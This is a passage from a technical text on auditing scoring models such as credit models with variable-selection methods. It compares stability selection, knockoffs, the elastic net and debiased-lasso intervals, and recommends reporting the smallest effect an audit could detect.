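Liu and Zhang point out that stability selection can drop an input that a single lasso run would have found. Suppose a credit model depends on how wealthy an applicant's neighbourhood is, and the data contain three nearly identical measures of this. In each of 100 runs, the lasso selects exactly one of the three at random, and their selection frequencies come out at 34, 33 and 33 percent. If the cutoff is 60 percent, the final list contains no measure of neighbourhood wealth.

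Faletto and Bien (2022) prove in *Cluster Stability Selection* that this can happen. In their theorem, the outcome depends on a hidden quantity and, slightly less strongly, on an observed input. The data also contain two equally good measurements of the hidden quantity, and these become more alike as the sample grows. In large samples, the lasso almost always selects one of the two measurements first and the observed input second. If each run stops there, the observed input's selection frequency approaches 100 percent, while each measurement's approaches only 50 percent.

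Faletto and Bien address this by grouping similar inputs into clusters and counting the runs that select at least one member of each cluster. In the neighbourhood example, the cluster's frequency is 100 percent. Meinshausen and Bühlmann had mentioned this approach, but Faletto and Bien worked out its properties. They also combine the members of each selected cluster into one input, for example by averaging them.

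One simulation had 200 cases and 100 inputs. Ten inputs had a correlation of 0.9 with an important hidden quantity, ten others had weaker effects of their own, and 80 were irrelevant. Ordinary stability selection tended to leave out the ten correlated inputs. The cluster version selected their group early and predicted better than both ordinary stability selection and the lasso. In genetic data from 1,058 lines of a small flowering plant, a version that weights each cluster member by how often it is selected gave the best predictions of flowering time.

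Some versions of stability selection do have a guarantee about omissions. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) bounds the number of inputs with a high selection probability that the method excludes, and Faletto and Bien extend this to clusters. Take the clusters that the lasso selects with a probability above θ when it has half the data. With a cutoff τ below one half, the expected number of these that the method misses is at most

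(1 − θ) / (1 − 2τ)

times the number that one lasso run on half the data would miss. For θ = 0.8 and τ = 0.3, that is half as many. The corresponding bound on false inclusions requires a cutoff above one half, so no single list comes with both guarantees. An auditor should generally prefer the low cutoff. Even then, the bound doesn't cover inputs that the lasso seldom selects, such as weak or rare ones.

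Resampling, like averaging over retrained models, describes what a procedure tends to select. The deployed model may use only one of the three neighbourhood measures in a selected cluster, so the auditor still has to change each one separately and check whether the score changes.

### Decoy inputs

In *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, Barber and Candès (2014) add a synthetic decoy, called a knockoff, for every input. Each knockoff has the same correlations with the other inputs as its original does. They construct the knockoffs without using the outcome, so the knockoffs add no information about the outcome beyond what the real inputs contain.

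The lasso then runs on the originals and decoys together, and the analyst lowers λ and notes when each one enters. An irrelevant input is equally likely to enter before or after its decoy. The number of decoys that beat their originals is therefore a good estimate of how many irrelevant inputs beat their decoys. The method keeps every input that beats its decoy and enters at λ = t or higher, using the lowest t for which

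(1 + number of winning decoys) / (number of winning inputs) ≤ target

Both counts include only winners that enter at t or higher. With 20 winning inputs and three winning decoys, the ratio is (3 + 1)/20, or 20 percent. Barber and Candès prove that the false discovery rate, the expected share of false inclusions on the list, is then no higher than the target. The inputs can be correlated in any way, but the outcome must be linear in them with normal noise, and there must be more cases than inputs.

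The decoys need the right correlations for this to work. In a test by Barber and Candès with correlations of 0.3 and a target false discovery rate of 20 percent, the actual rate was 46 percent with decoys made by shuffling the cases and 12 percent with proper decoys.

The false discovery rate is the share of selected inputs that are irrelevant. It doesn't measure how many relevant inputs were missed, so even an empty list has a rate of zero. The main simulation had 3,000 cases and 1,000 inputs, 30 of them relevant. With a target of 20 percent, the false discovery rate was 15 percent, but the method found only 61.5 percent of the relevant inputs, missing about 12 of the 30 on average. A standard alternative found 49 percent.

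The method also returns either no inputs or at least five, because the formula requires 1 divided by the number of winning inputs to be 20 percent or less even when no decoy wins. If a model relies on only three inputs, an auditor who uses knockoffs with this target may well get an empty list.

### Decoys under strong correlation

Knockoffs find fewer relevant inputs when the inputs are highly correlated. In Barber and Candès's own tests at the highest correlations, the method typically selected fewer than five inputs, although 30 were relevant.

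*Decorrelation Before Variable Selection* (Nouraie and Muller, 2026) partly explains why selection leaves out relevant inputs. A relevant input reliably scores higher than its decoy only if the two differ enough, but strong correlations among the inputs force each decoy to resemble its original. If two inputs have a correlation r above 0.5, and both decoys are equally correlated with their originals, that decoy-original correlation is at least 2r − 1. At r = 0.95 this is 0.9, so a relevant input will often score below its decoy by chance.

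Removing the correlations before selecting can also cause problems. For data with more cases than inputs, Nouraie and Muller consider fixed linear transformations that make correlated inputs uncorrelated. They prove that any such transformation must change the coefficients, break the independence of the noise, or discard information. One common transformation replaces each input with the part that earlier inputs don't explain. In their example, two relevant inputs each have a coefficient of 1, and an irrelevant input comes between them in the order. After the transformation, the irrelevant input has a coefficient of −0.375, so even a perfect selection method would include it.

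In most recent experiments, omissions are the main problem. *Differentially Private Model-X Knockoffs via Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform* (2025) tests a privacy-protecting version of knockoffs at correlations up to 0.6. Stronger correlation mainly reduced the share of relevant inputs found, and the false discovery rate stayed under control. *GRIP2* (2026) reports the same pattern for several knockoff methods, with the share falling especially steeply above 0.6. Its proposed method had a smaller drop at 0.8.

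*Model Selection for SLOPE Models* (Feser and Evangelou, 2026) compares several ways of tuning SLOPE, a relative of the lasso that penalises larger coefficients more heavily. The methods included cross-validation, knockoffs and variants of stability selection, and none controlled the false discovery rate in every setting. Knockoffs did best, but still exceeded the target substantially when correlation was moderate or strong. An auditor who uses knockoffs outside the conditions of the original theorem may therefore have to deal with irrelevant inputs that were selected as well as relevant ones that were left out.

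### Keeping correlated inputs together

Other methods change the penalty so that similar inputs tend to stay together. The elastic net adds a ridge penalty to the lasso's:

λ Σⱼ |γⱼ| + (μ/2) Σⱼ γⱼ²

The elastic net's second penalty term squares the coefficients, so it is smaller for two medium-sized coefficients than for one large one. Suppose two inputs have a correlation of 0.95 and least-squares coefficients of 1.5 and 0.5. The lasso selects only the stronger input when λ is between 0.975 and 1.975. With μ = 0.2, the elastic net adds the weaker input once λ falls below 1.74, which shrinks the width of that range from 1 to 0.24.

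The group lasso penalises the combined size of each group's coefficients, so it selects or drops all the variables in a group together. The analyst has to define the groups in advance, and one relevant variable can cause many irrelevant ones in its group to be selected.

Liu and Zhang tested several of these methods on 1,000 simulated cases with 1,000 inputs, of which 300 were relevant. A hundred of the relevant inputs were independent. Another hundred formed ten groups of near-copies, with correlations of about 0.9. The last hundred formed ten groups that were correlated only because of how the data were generated. Liu and Zhang required a method to find just one input from each group of near-copies and counted any others as errors, so each method had 210 inputs to find.

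| Method | Share of the 210 found | Share of the list counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 26% | 58% |
| Stability selection | 14% | 44% |
| Liu and Zhang's method | 52% | 48% |
| Elastic net | 98% | 21% |

The elastic net found 98 percent by keeping nearly all the inputs, 959 of 1,000 on average. Listing all 1,000 would find 100 percent, with 21 percent of the list correct. Stability selection was based on the adaptive lasso, which reduces the penalty on inputs that look important in a first fit. The adaptive lasso alone found 33 percent, so resampling more than halved the number found. With 2,000 cases, stability selection found 57 percent, but only 17 percent of its list was correct, so its results seem to depend heavily on the setting. For an auditor who can check entries easily, Liu and Zhang's method made the best trade-off here, but it still missed about half of the inputs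 it should have found.

### Intervals for unselected inputs

Instead of a list, the debiased lasso gives an interval for every input, selected or not. The version in van de Geer, Bühlmann and colleagues (2013), in *On asymptotically optimal confidence regions and tests for high-dimensional models*, starts from the lasso coefficient β̂ⱼ and adds a correction:

b̂ⱼ = β̂ⱼ + (Σᵢ rᵢⱼeᵢ) / (Σᵢ rᵢⱼxᵢⱼ)

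Here eᵢ is the lasso's prediction error for case i, and rᵢⱼ is the part of input j that a second lasso can't predict from the other inputs. Post-double-selection uses a similar second regression. If the lasso dropped input j, then β̂ⱼ is zero and the whole estimate comes from the correction. If the input was wrongly dropped, the errors still reflect its effect, and the correction uses them to estimate its coefficient.

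The 95 percent interval is approximately

b̂ⱼ ± 1.96σ / (τⱼ√n)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and τⱼ is the standard deviation of the leftover part rᵢⱼ.

Suppose a reviewer has a log of 2,000 credit scores, with noise of σ = 1. The lasso drops a forbidden characteristic that 10 percent of applicants have. Its standard deviation is 0.3, but the other inputs explain 75 percent of its variance, which leaves a residual standard deviation of τ = 0.15. The standard error is then 0.149. If the corrected estimate is 0.10, the interval runs from −0.19 to 0.39, so the data are compatible with anything from no effect to an effect of 0.39 points. If 0.3 points would be enough to change the verdict, the reviewer can't clear the model on this evidence, even though the lasso dropped the characteristic.

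The same formula gives the smallest detectable effect before the reviewer sees any result. A true effect equal to the half-width of the interval would be detected only half the time. For an 80 percent chance of an interval that excludes zero, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. In this example, the figures depend strongly on correlation:

| Variance explained by other inputs | Half-width of interval | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection |
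|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 75% | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 96% | 0.73 | 1.04 |
| 99% | 1.46 | 2.09 |

Strong correlation makes the interval wide, and a wide interval means the data contain little information about this input. The table applies to one input named in advance. If the reviewer tests all 4,000 candidates and corrects for the number of tests, 0.42 becomes about 0.78.

The interval is valid under several assumptions:

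- **Linearity.** The score is a linear function of the inputs plus independent noise, and the reviewer has a good estimate of σ.
- **Few relevant inputs.** Their number must be small compared with √n / log p. With 2,000 scores and 4,000 candidates, that ratio is only about 5, so the bank's list of ten is already a concern. With 100,000 scores the ratio is about 38.
- **Limited overlap.** No input may be nearly a combination of the others, and each input may depend on only a modest number of them.

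The second condition describes a rate as the sample grows and doesn't set a precise limit. Like post-double-selection, the interval can still be misleading when the lasso misses many inputs of moderate strength. A surrogate for a nonlinear model also violates the first condition because its errors are partly systematic, so the interval then describes an average effect at best.

### What to report beside a selected set

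An audit report that presents a selected set should state the penalty level, how the analyst chose it and whether the software rescaled the inputs. Few readers will know what λ = 0.29 means, so the report should also give the smallest coefficient at which each input of interest would be selected.

The report should list each selected input with its close substitutes and show how much swapping them in worsens the model's fit. If the analyst used clusters, the report should name every member and say how often the lasso selected at least one. A reader can then see that "gordon" stands for a whole signature, or that a permitted input could be standing in for a forbidden one.

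For each dangerous input and each method, the report should also give the smallest effect that the audit would probably have detected. With the log of 500 records, the lasso at λ = 0.29 has an 80 percent chance of selecting the portable-scanner flag only if the flag adds at least 3.3 points to the score. An interval for that flag would have the same chance of detecting an effect of about 1.3 points, if the interval's assumptions hold and the flag is unrelated to the other inputs. The flag's true effect is 2 points, so the interval would probably detect it even though the lasso would probably leave the flag out.

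When the assumptions are doubtful, the auditor can plant flaws of known size in copies of the model to measure the smallest detectable effect. If an effect too small to detect would still change the verdict, the report should call the result for the input inconclusive. The auditor then needs more records, oversampling or permission to query the model.
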